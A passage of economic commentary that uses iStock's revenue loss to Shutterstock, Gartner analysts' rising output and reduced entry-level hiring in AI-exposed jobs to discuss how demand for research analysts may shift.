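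The stock-image business shows that one company's revenue can fall when its industry's does not. By Pickerell's estimates, iStock's yearly revenue fell from about $375 million in 2010 to $220 million in 2014, while Shutterstock's grew from $80 million to $328 million. The two companies' combined revenue rose by a fifth, which an investor watching only iStock would have missed. Much of iStock's business had gone to Shutterstock, which was cheaper and offered many of the same pictures.

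Analysts who leave Gartner can't take its price databases or its record of client conversations with them, so independent analysts can replace its commentary more easily than its benchmarks. If clients paid mainly for commentary, some of the work could move to small firms and independents. If they paid mainly for data, Gartner could keep the clients and still need fewer analysts.

Output per analyst affects the number of jobs more than the share price does. Each Gartner analyst now publishes 31% more, so the firm could match its earlier output with 24% fewer analysts, and it might do so if subscriptions stopped growing.

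Future supply also depends on whether firms train beginners. American employers have been hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, including market research analyst jobs. If research firms do the same, a shortage of experienced analysts might not appear until the 2030s, when it could raise their pay even if the market had shrunk.
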